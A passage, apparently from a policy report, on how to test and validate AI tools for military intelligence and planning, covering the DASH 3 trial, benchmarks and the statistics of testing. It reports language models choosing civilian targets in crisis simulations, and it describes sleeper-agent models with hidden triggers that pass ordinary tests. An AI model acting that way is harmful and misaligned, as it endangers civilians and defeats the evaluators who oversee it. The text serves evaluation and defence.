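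*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) shows how a test can grade a report of this kind in parts. One part checks whether the model has extracted the technical traces of an intrusion and matched the attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, and a program can mark these tasks. Another grades the wider analysis on criteria from human experts. The two parts need separate scores because a model can extract every trace correctly and still blame the wrong attacker.

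Directive 203 is only a partial test of good analysis. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, had 41 postgraduate students grade 27 reports on six reasoning problems, three students to a report. In a second experiment, the graders had basic training first, which improved their agreement with each other and with experienced evaluators. The results also depended on whether every standard counted equally or evidence and reasoning counted for more. Tetlock and Mellers have called the agencies' belief that reports with higher marks contain more accurate judgements "a massive institutional bet", and the experiments did not test that belief.

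Judging an analysis by how carefully it describes its sources may be riskier when AI wrote the text. A human analyst who describes sources carefully has probably thought about them carefully, but a model can learn to write such descriptions as a matter of style. The Air Force is still working out how to verify that a model complies with the directive, and one unit has proposed the question as a research topic in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

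### The cost of each kind of error

Even a perfect assessment doesn't settle what to do, because that also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the four vehicles are rocket launchers. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm (acting when they are not) and *M* the harm from a miss (failing to act when they are), each measured against the right choice in that situation.

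On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only when the vehicles are harmless. Not acting costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the analyst puts the probability at 30 percent, and the commander is deciding whether to disperse the depot's fuel. A false alarm wastes a day of driving, which counts as 1, and a miss could mean losing the depot, which counts as 9. The threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The analyst's estimate is above that, so the commander should disperse the fuel.

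The minister must instead decide whether to approve a strike across the border if a drone finds the vehicles again. A false alarm could kill civilians and start a war, so it counts as 9. A miss counts as 1, since the dispersal has already removed most of the danger. The threshold is now 90 percent, so the minister should refuse at 30 percent. The same estimate justifies action in the other decision, so the two decision-makers can respond differently without either having misread the intelligence.

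Rough estimates of the harm from each error are enough. At 30 percent, dispersal remains the better choice as long as a miss does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. But the formula compares only two choices, and searching the roads might be better than either. It also puts fuel, lives and the risk of war on one scale. An AI system can do the division, but the people responsible for the decision have to decide how much weight each harm gets.

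Analysts should report how likely something is separately from how bad it would be. Marcoci and colleagues quote a warning from Friedman and Zeckhauser, who study intelligence estimates, that readers misunderstand an estimate unless likelihood and severity are identified separately and then considered together. If a system writes only "launcher threat: yes", it has already applied a threshold, and a minister may be relying on a threshold that suited a depot.

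### Feasible plans and the Nellis trial

A commander first needs a plan that the available forces can carry out. The Nellis trial tested this, and an AI system's plans did far better than people's. However, the Air Force's own account shows that the result is less general than it first appears.

The trial, DASH 3, was part of a 2025 series of Air Force experiments and took place at an unclassified centre in Las Vegas. In a simulated battle, American, Canadian and British operators tried tools from six industry teams and one Air Force team. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, a leader of the programme, attributing the 97 percent figure to the "best in machine-class solutions", so it is the best result, not the average for machine plans. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one of the AI tools made fewer errors than the human planners,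 which leaves the performance of the others unknown.

The human figures, 48 percent viable in about 19 minutes, describe typical performance, so comparing them with the best tool's results favours the tool. Henley's account also doesn't identify the raters or give the number of plans, so 97 percent could mean 32 of 33 plans or 970 of 1,000. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 49 points, even with a few dozen plans on each side. But raters who knew which plans came from software could widen the gap, and so could the vendor's preparation of the data.

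The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI plans in the previous experiment, DASH 2, had contained subtle errors such as the wrong type of sensor for the weather conditions. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of whether developers had fixed that kind of error.

The two experiments also show that a viability percentage is not enough to judge a tool by. In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander can read. A tool could score 97 percent by producing 300 small variations on one workable plan. If the faults in plans were independent, a human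 staff whose plans are viable 48 percent of the time would have at least one viable plan among three about 86 percent of the time. A fairer test would count the clearly different options that pass an expert's check and account for the time the check takes.

Machine errors may be less independent than human ones. In one DASH 2 case, a single change to an algorithm was projected to raise the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. If that projection is right, one fault made at least a fifth of that tool's recommendations invalid. A commander comparing several of its options could have found the same flaw in all of them. The developers would need to test the change on new problems to confirm the improvement.

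### Lawful plans and a reacting enemy

A feasible plan can still be illegal. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models do so. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 made decisions for nations in 90 multi-round crisis simulations set in three regions. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military, and scored civilian harm with a simulated casualty value.

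All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early rounds to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing the models on one question at a time would miss that rise.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the rates shouldn't be applied to systems in use in late 2026. Drinkall also used publicly available models and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The nearly fourfold difference between two models in the same test is the more lasting result. An office that chooses a supplier on price or speed may end up with a planning tool that proposes unlawful strikes more often than a competitor's would.

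Avoiding civilian targets is a minimum requirement. A model that never recommended force would meet it but be no use to a commander. An attack on a military target can also be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A count of civilian targets does not measure this, so in the farm case, with the family 200 metres away, a military lawyer has to judge the particular strike.

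The enemy's reaction needs its own test. The War on the Rocks essay on headquarters staffs warns that an adversary can mislead an AI-assisted headquarters with decoy formations and false signals, without touching its software. The four vehicles could be ordinary trucks that the enemy parked under netting to make the commander move the fuel onto open roads. In that case a false alarm would lead to something much worse than a day of driving, and the 10 percent threshold would be too low.

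Testers can look for this weakness by giving the plan to officers who play the enemy and have time to respond. They can also falsify one input at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. A plan that fails if one report is false may still be the best available, but the commander needs to know which report it depends on.

### Options and summaries for policymakers

A policymaker's paper needs to offer a real range of options and state the drawbacks of each clearly. Before testing a system, an office could ask experienced officials to list the options they would take seriously in a given case. It could then count how many of these appear in the system's output and check whether the output describes the drawbacks of each in equal detail. A paper that lists the dangers of every option except the recommended one hides a trade-off, even if all the dangers are real.

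The paper must also summarise its sources faithfully. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a benchmark, or standard set of test items, for this. Human experts, with AI help, assembled claims that a tester can compare with the source reports. Checking claims against a report is closer to a policy adviser's work than a general exam is, because a claim can be true and still misrepresent the report.

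Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal omissions, so the minister's summary in the farm case would probably pass despite what it leaves out. To find omissions, the tester has to start from the source, list what the minister needs to know and look for each item in the summary.

### Whether foreign-policy preferences can be right or wrong

Models may also favour certain kinds of policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Swapping countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses. For each scenario, at least two people who had not written it checked for leading language.

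In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void. The disputed land has valuable resources, and the country's analysts think its forces could at least match the other side's there. The model must choose between accepting the treaty and rushing troops in to occupy the land. The pairs of countries include India and Pakistan, Germany and France, and the United States and Mexico.

Jensen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. All seven are now old, so the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a supplier. Jensen and colleagues conclude that using unadapted models in high-stakes foreign policy is risky and recommend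 fine-tuning. Several of the researchers worked for Scale AI, which sells adapted military models and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

The fixed responses limit what the benchmark can show about a model as a policy adviser. In the treaty scenario, a minister would want to hear about negotiation, arbitration and delay, but the model cannot choose any of them. The test measures which of the fixed responses a model tends to choose, but not whether it would have thought of a better option.

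Jensen and colleagues state that their questions have no objectively correct answers, and Drinkall takes the same view of strategic decisions. The error-cost formula helps explain why. Two advisers can agree on the probability that the other country will back down and still disagree about sending troops, because they weigh a lost province and a possible war differently. Data can improve the probability estimate, but the weights depend on what a government values. A low escalation score is not necessarily good, since restraint can be the worse mistake when an attack is coming.

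Some aspects of a model's preferences can still be right or wrong. If the question gives the probability and both costs, the advice should change when the probability crosses the threshold set by those costs. The advice should also stay the same when the wording changes but the facts don't. Jensen and colleagues cite wargame research in which models failed this test. A government can also compare the advice with its own written policy, although a high score wouldn't show that the policy is wise.

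Differences in a model's advice between countries are harder to interpret. Replacing the United States and Mexico with India and Pakistan changes more than the names, because India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. Different advice is evidence of bias only if the real differences between the countries don't justify it. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and foreign-policy professionals. This would show how far a model's answers differ from those of the people it would advise, though experts from one country may share blind spots.

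### Grading by experts and by judge models

Many of these qualities have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge them. Human experts can recognise an unworkable plan or a missing option, but they often disagree. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected 960 ratings of 240 model answers to prompts about maritime and military-related decisions, such as whether to engage an adversary's ship. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 across the six qualities rated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

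Raters agreed most on whether an answer proposed clear actions. They agreed less on whether it showed its assumptions, sources or reasoning, and least on how much uncertainty it conveyed. Answers that seemed plausible and actionable often had little visible support. Nias and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real ambiguity in the answers, but vague rating instructions could also cause it. Training results from Marcoci and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement is avoidable.

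Judge models are cheaper than human experts and can grade thousands of reports. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared one with human experts on ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Five experts judged each pair without knowing which method had produced which report. The judge model's choice matched an individual expert's 68 percent of the time, while two experts matched each other 58 percent of the time. Because there were only 50 human judgements, the judge model's true agreement rate could plausibly be from 54 to 80 percent.

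A judge model may agree with experts more than they agree with each other because it predicts the majority view well. If each expert sides with the majority 70 percent of the time, two of them will agree about 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge model that always gave the majority answer would match an individual expert 70 percent of the time, but that wouldn't show that the majority was right.

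Judge models also make errors. They can reward tidy formatting, length and jargon, as the studies of persona prompts suggested. A judge model that sees only the finished report cannot check whether a cited source supports the claim, or whether the writer ignored a conflicting one. It may also have been trained on much the same text as the model it is grading, and so accept the same false assumptions. An office can reduce these problems by giving the judge model the source files, asking about one quality at a time and having trained experts regrade a sample. The sample should include reports that the judge model rated highly, because errors in those reports are the most likely to reach a commander or minister.

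Another approach is to measure what people achieve with a report. *Insights Generator* (2026) did this with two systems that diagnose faults in AI agents. Twelve experts rated 23 of the systems' findings and barely agreed (alpha = 0.10). The two systems' average ratings were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Practitioners then used the reports to repair an agent, without knowing which system had written them. The agent's performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with one system's reports, but only 16.2 with the other's.

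The farm case could work the same way in an exercise where the organisers know what the vehicles are. Some analysts would receive the AI draft and others only the original record, and the organisers would compare their judgements. Planning staffs could run the same comparison, with officers playing the enemy. Ministers' papers seldom have a known outcome, but an office can still ask readers afterwards which options they had, what each would cost and how sure the analysts were, then compare their answers with the file.

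## What testing a system can and cannot establish

An exercise in which the organisers know what the vehicles are produces a score that describes how a system performed on certain cases, with certain users, on certain days. A commander then has to decide how far to rely on that score in a case that no tester has seen. That decision requires an argument connecting the test results to the new case, and the argument can fail even if the testing was honest and the score was high.

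### Verification, validation and accreditation

Suppose the office in the farm case buys a tool that reads the drone record and drafts the analyst's report. The contract requires a source link for every claim, an approved confidence phrase for every judgement, and a finished draft within a minute. Verification means checking that the tool does what the contract specifies. A program can do most of this by counting links and timing drafts.

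System validation means gathering evidence that the tool is fit for a specific use, by specific users, under specific conditions. Here that means finding out whether analysts at this headquarters, using the tool with hazy video, judge sightings well enough for the commander to decide about the fuel depot. The tool could meet every term of the contract and still be unfit for this use, because a draft with perfect links can leave out the specialist's view that the vehicles were fuel trucks.

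Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the tool for that use. The official, perhaps the headquarters' chief of intelligence, reads the evidence, weighs the remaining risk and signs. The decision adds no evidence about whether the tool works, because an official can accredit an unvalidated tool to meet a deadline or refuse a working one out of caution.

Evidence that supports one use of a system may not support another. Suppose the tool overestimates the probability that launchers are present by 15 percentage points. At the depot, where the threshold for acting was 10 percent, this mostly causes needless driving. For a strike across the border, where the threshold was 90 percent, the tool could raise a true 80 percent to 95 and trigger a strike that kills a family. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all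 respects and under all conditions, so any claim of dependability has to be explicit. A claim such as "validated for military use" is too vague to test.

### Five premises behind "it passed its tests"

People often reason that a system passed its tests, so they can rely on it for the decision in front of them. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The test measured the quality that the decision depends on.
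2. The test cases resemble the real ones.
3. The testers tried enough cases.
4. The system has not changed since the test.
5. Users behave as they did in the test.

An official who is 90 percent sure of each of five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59 percent sure that all five hold.

### Measuring the right quality

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Suppose the office scores its tool by how often the draft matches its analysts' conclusions in past cases. The score measures agreement with the analysts, even where they were wrong, so if they have always been too quick to identify launchers, a tool that copies them gets a perfect score.

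A test can also measure a real skill that matters less than it seems. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, and therefore favours revising the measures during development (CNAS, 2025). In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, the best tool scored 97 percent for generating courses of action. That is one of 13 steps in the programme's framework for producing a plan that forces can execute (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The other 12 steps need their own tests, and so does the whole sequence, because a system can do well on each step and still perform poorly on the overall task.

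Testers can look for evidence of construct validity by comparing scores with a measure closer to the decision, such as the quality of analysts' judgements in exercises. If tools with higher scores also lead to better judgements, the score is probably measuring something useful. Testers can also try to raise the score without improving the work, for example by padding every draft with extra caveats. If the score rises, it is partly measuring something other than the quality of the work.

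### Cases that resemble the real ones

Models often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that recognises flooded buildings from above. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Conditions in the same place can also change over time. Models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

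A test of an intelligence system can produce too high a score even if every answer in the key is correct, because testers can use only cases whose answer they know. To check a judgement about four vehicles, for example, they would need a later photograph or a captured document. Clear weather, repeated flights and careless enemies make such proof more likely, but they also make the original judgement easier. The test leaves out hazy sightings that nobody ever resolved, though these are the cases in which analysts most need help.

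The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, calls for testers to keep an independent set of cases that share no items with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. The set includes familiar conditions, new ones and some faulty inputs. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match both the training data and the place where forces will use the system. A test is easier when its data closely match the training data and more informative when they closely match the place of use.

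DASH 3 shows how hard it is to achieve the second kind of match. Its tools ran on unclassified approximations of military data, because certifying new software as secure for the real networks might have taken months. Colonel Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team observed no hallucinations, but the tools worked from only about 20 pages of briefing material. A wartime headquarters would have far more material, much of it contradictory.

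An office can collect better evidence once people are using the system. It can draw a random sample of real questions, including the badly worded ones, and have experts establish the answers. It should also report how many answers the experts couldn't establish, because the test leaves out that share of the job.

### An enemy who picks the cases

Random sampling works when cases arise naturally, since haze is no more likely to form over a farm if the software handles it badly. An enemy, however, can look for inputs that make the software fail and use them repeatedly. Suppose the drone tool misreads one arrangement of netting in a thousand. Random testing would put its failure rate at 0.1 percent. An enemy who discovers that arrangement can put it over every launcher, raising the failure rate for those launchers to 100 percent even though the tool hasn't changed. The test was accurate for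 the mixture of cases it sampled.

The enemy can also interfere earlier. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe corrupted training data, false sensor readings and "sleeper agents", which are models altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A sleeper agent could pass any number of ordinary tests, because the fault shows only when a test includes the trigger. Researchers have produced these behaviours in experiments, and some survived standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue only that such failures could plausibly affect military systems, not that they have.

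Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its faults. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that a Pentagon pilot on medical uses of language models found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases. Such findings are useful for repairs, but counting them doesn't give a failure rate, because the attackers were looking for faults instead of sampling ordinary requests. If a red team finds nothing, that is evidence about what attackers with its skill, time and access can do, but a foreign intelligence service may have more of all three.

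### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers run *n* cases and the tool makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the bound is:

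*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a tool makes no errors in 300 test cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but a tool that fails in 1 percent of cases would still get through 300 without an error about one time in 20. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

Whether a 1 percent error rate is good enough depends on how many decisions follow and how serious an error is. At that rate, making one judgement for each of the 13,000 targets of Operation Epic Fury would mean 130 wrong judgements.

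The work needed to demonstrate a rate grows quickly as the rate gets lower. The last column of this table assumes that experts can establish the right answer for 100 cases a day, which is optimistic for intelligence work.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
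| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considered failure rates as low as one in a billion. If that rate is per hour of operation, the 3/*n* rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly testers have been finding and fixing faults, and concluded that these still require excessive testing.

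In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded that the reliability required of the most critical software was often impossible to achieve and even more often impossible to demonstrate. Even if a system were that reliable, its owners could not know it from testing.

Ashmore (2014), working at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he thought this was unlikely to be practical in every case. He also argued that engineers miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Running 300 test cases is practical for a tool that drafts spare-parts requests, and a 1 percent bound on its error rate may be all that job needs. Testing alone is inadequate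 when a decision can tolerate only very rare errors.

Two common mistakes make a test look larger than it is. The first is counting related cases as if they were independent. If 300 questions all concern the same six sightings, the tool could get all of them right because it happened to read six scenes correctly, so the test may be worth little more than six cases. The second is applying the overall bound on the error rate to a special condition. If only 30 of 300 unrelated cases involved haze, the bound for hazy scenes is about 10 percent, even if the tool made no errors in all 300.

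Adding a second system as a check helps less than multiplying the two systems' miss rates suggests. If the drone tool and a checking model each miss 1 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 error in 10,000. But if they were trained on similar text and images, they may miss the same errors, and together they could still miss close to 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written versions of a program, which depends on the versions failing independently.

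Mathematical proof can establish some things that testing can't. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends using formal methods, which rely on such proofs, alongside physical tests. Engineers might prove, for example, that the software around a model never opens a forbidden file. But they couldn't prove that the model judges sightings soundly, because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of a sound judgement.

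### Changes after the test

After testing, the supplier may update the model, someone at headquarters may rewrite the instructions, and new files reach the retrieval system every day. Even a change as small as the single algorithm adjustment in DASH 2 can alter results sharply, and 300 test cases without an error on the old version would not show whether the new one performs worse.

The tool's accuracy can fall even if its software stays the same, for example when the neighbouring army buys new netting. Engineers call this drift. The Department of Defense's operational-test manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. It also calls for testers to support early detection of drift and the ability to return to an earlier version. CSET also recommends regularly certifying the units that use a system, because their operators change.

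A new model needs a full validation. For a minor update, an office can rerun its old cases on both versions and look at every answer that changed. It also needs fresh cases, because developers tend to fix the faults that the old cases exposed.

In March 2026, the Pentagon gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's models, so it had to plan to replace them on a large scale. The estimate that recertification would take 12 to 18 months appears to come from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, whom Reuters quoted in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026). Saunders had helped the military introduce chatbots, but his figure is one contractor's estimate for replacing an existing system, not an official schedule. Another contractor spoke only of "months".

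Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, whose prompts and workflows its developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool. Officials would then have to approve the result for military networks.

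Much of that approval concerns security, so even 18 months of it could leave the quality of the new model's judgements untested. Long approvals also tempt offices to keep an outdated model or skip the tests. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the National Defense University, describes the temptation to skip tests when an armed force adopts a tool to save time, since sustained evaluation uses up some of the time saved. It also warns that commanders may judge a system's results using the same data systems that informed the decision. If the software that mistook the vehicles for launchers also examines the photographs after the strike, it may report four destroyed launchers and count its mistake as a success.

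### People and systems together

Testing an accurate system by itself can't establish whether people will make accurate decisions with it. Suppose the drone tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. An analyst reviews its answers, corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, and wrongly overrules 9 of the 90 right ones. Together they are right in 86 cases, fewer than the tool alone. If the analyst overrules only 2 of the right answers, they are right in 93.

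*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Compared with the better of the two, they tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Combining tended to help when the person was better than the system, and to hurt when the system was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved older kinds of AI, and the averages cover very different tasks.

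A later experiment with language models found a larger gap. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the British public invented medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Those models are now old, and a trained analyst is likely to ask better questions than a member of the public. But the result shows why testing a model alone can't replace testing it with its users.

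Military trials have often not compared people using an AI tool with the tool alone or people alone. Breaking Defense reports one viability figure for the best DASH 3 tool and another for human planners, but none for planners using that tool. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said the AI gave the team "a solid starting point to build from". This comment is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether the team's finished plans were more or less than 97 percent viable.

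The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, has issued an announcement asking for tests of people alone, AI alone and the two working together, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. An office could test the drone tool this way by assigning cases at random to these three conditions and scoring the final judgement in each. Some of the AI drafts should contain known errors, since a test in which the tool is always right can't show whether analysts catch its mistakes.

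Analysts can also behave differently in a test than at work. Those who know they are being observed may check every source. After six months of good drafts from the tool and too little sleep, they may check none, and the combined failure rate of analyst and tool can move towards that of the tool alone. A test with new users therefore doesn't validate the tool for experienced ones. Repeating the test after some months of ordinary use, under realistic time pressure, would give better evidence.

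### Official guidance for generative AI

Official American guidance on testing is more detailed for older kinds of AI than for generative AI, which includes language models. The 2024 operational-test manual, as issued, concentrates on systems that learn from labelled examples, such as image recognition. It explicitly excludes generative AI, though an update is planned once suitable procedures mature. The 2025 guidebook for tests during development also leaves generative AI to future releases. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and their configurations change quickly.

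Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced guidance that does cover generative AI. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a set of assessments for project leaders, with 33 tools added for the risks of generative AI. A screening guide helps them decide whether generative AI suits the job. The toolkit is a technical resource, so it can't replace an operational test by independent testers. An earlier CDAO briefing, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), defines an operational test as one that runs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

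In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build a common testing system under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the system would run any supplier's model against benchmarks set by the government, on unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The government also wants automated red-teaming, tests with failing networks, and benchmarks that developers can't easily game. Continuous monitoring would let agencies assess new models as they appear. The request covers most of the five premises, but it describes what the government hopes to buy, and GenAI.mil had already been open for three months when it was made.

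Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a cross-functional Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing until the team finishes. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets or plans.

An office that needs to test a language model now can still use much of the 2024 manual. Withholding test cases from the developer, watching for drift and measuring how users react to unexpected behaviour make as much sense for a chatbot as for image recognition. The manual is less helpful for marking free text, where two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

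### The reply that nobody validates people

Defenders of these systems can answer that armed forces rarely validate human judgement either. They don't test a colonel on 300 cases before giving him a headquarters. In DASH 3, only 48 percent of the human plans were viable. Commanders also use older planning software, although Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. If an office requires validation only for AI, it may reject a good tool and keep a worse method that it has never measured.

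A tool that misjudges 5 percent of sightings is an improvement if analysts working without it misjudge 10 percent and the errors are equally serious. In that case, demanding that the tool never fail would lead to avoidable deaths. An office that has never measured its analysts' error rate can't know whether the tool is an improvement, which is a good reason to include people working without it in every test.

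But the 48 percent figure is a poor measure of ordinary human performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately put the operators outside their normal training, under stress and with one hour to solve the problems. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators were also used to real networks and real performance data. The trial shows that a well-prepared tool can beat people on unfamiliar problems, which do arise in war, but it doesn't measure how often experienced staff fail at work they trained for.

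People have usually passed some tests too, though not statistical ones. An officer has a record of years of exercises, supervised decisions and reports from superiors. That record is weak validation, because promotion boards make mistakes and success in peacetime exercises may not predict success in war. A new model has no such record in the job, and once a model has one, an update can make it out of date.

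Errors are also distributed differently when many headquarters use the same model. Suppose 20 headquarters each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a certain decoy for a launcher. If their analysts err independently, about two headquarters will be wrong, and the other 18 can point out the mistake. If all 20 rely on one model with the same 10 percent failure rate, there is a 90 percent chance that none is wrong and a 10 percent chance that all are. The average number of errors is the same, but when the model is wrong, no headquarters has a correct assessment to challenge the others with. Analysts who share training and assumptions can also make the same mistakes, so real staffs fall somewhere between these two cases. A force can accept a tool that is only as accurate as its analysts for local decisions, but it should require higher accuracy before the same tool advises every headquarters.

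## Checking a single output before a decision

A shared tool that is right in 95 percent of cases still gets one report in 20 wrong, and its accuracy score doesn't show which one. An output check examines a single answer before someone acts on it. The check can use information that testers didn't have, such as this morning's image and the decision that depends on the answer.

A validated system can still fail because the case is among the few percent it gets wrong, because conditions have changed, or because someone gave it an outdated file. The error can also come from another model. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that errors can build up when one model uses another's output. If four models in a row are each right 97 percent of the time, and any error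 spoils the result, the final document is right only about 89 percent of the time.

Reviewers make errors too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40 of them but also doubts 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 865 reports that pass, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2 percent, down from 5 percent before the check. Only about 30 percent of the 135 doubted reports are wrong, so they need a closer look rather than outright rejection.

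### Four kinds of claim

The right check depends on what kind of claim the output makes. The farm case can supply an example of each:

| Kind of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | The site was empty at 09:15 | Trace it to the source, and find out how old the source is |
| Inference | The vehicles were probably rocket launchers | Compare it with other explanations of the same evidence |
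| Forecast | The vehicles will probably return by Friday | Look at the record of many similar forecasts |
| Recommendation | Disperse the fuel | Write down the harms it weighs, and how heavily |

The sentence "Disperse the fuel, because the launchers filmed at 05:40 will probably return by Friday" combines a fact (a drone filmed something at 05:40), an inference (it filmed launchers), a forecast (they will probably return by Friday) and advice (disperse the fuel). A reviewer who confirms that the drone filmed something at 05:40 has checked only the fact. Reviewers can split such a sentence into its parts and check the facts first, because an error there affects the other parts.

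### Tracing a fact to its source

To trace a fact, the reviewer confirms that the cited passage exists and supports the whole claim, then checks whether it is an original record or another summary. Two reports that quote the same villager count as one source.

A citation is a poor substitute for checking the output. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that between 50 and 90 percent of models' answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. GPT-4o is now old, and a language model did much of the checking, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems or intelligence files. But the results show that a model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim.

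Many answers give the reviewer little information about what they are based on. In the ratings that Nias and colleagues collected, answers averaged 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and actionability, but only 2.43 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters judged how answers would come across to a decision-maker and did not look for specific factual errors, so the scores don't show how many answers were wrong. They do suggest that a reader's first impression is a poor guide to whether an answer is well supported.

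### The school in Minab

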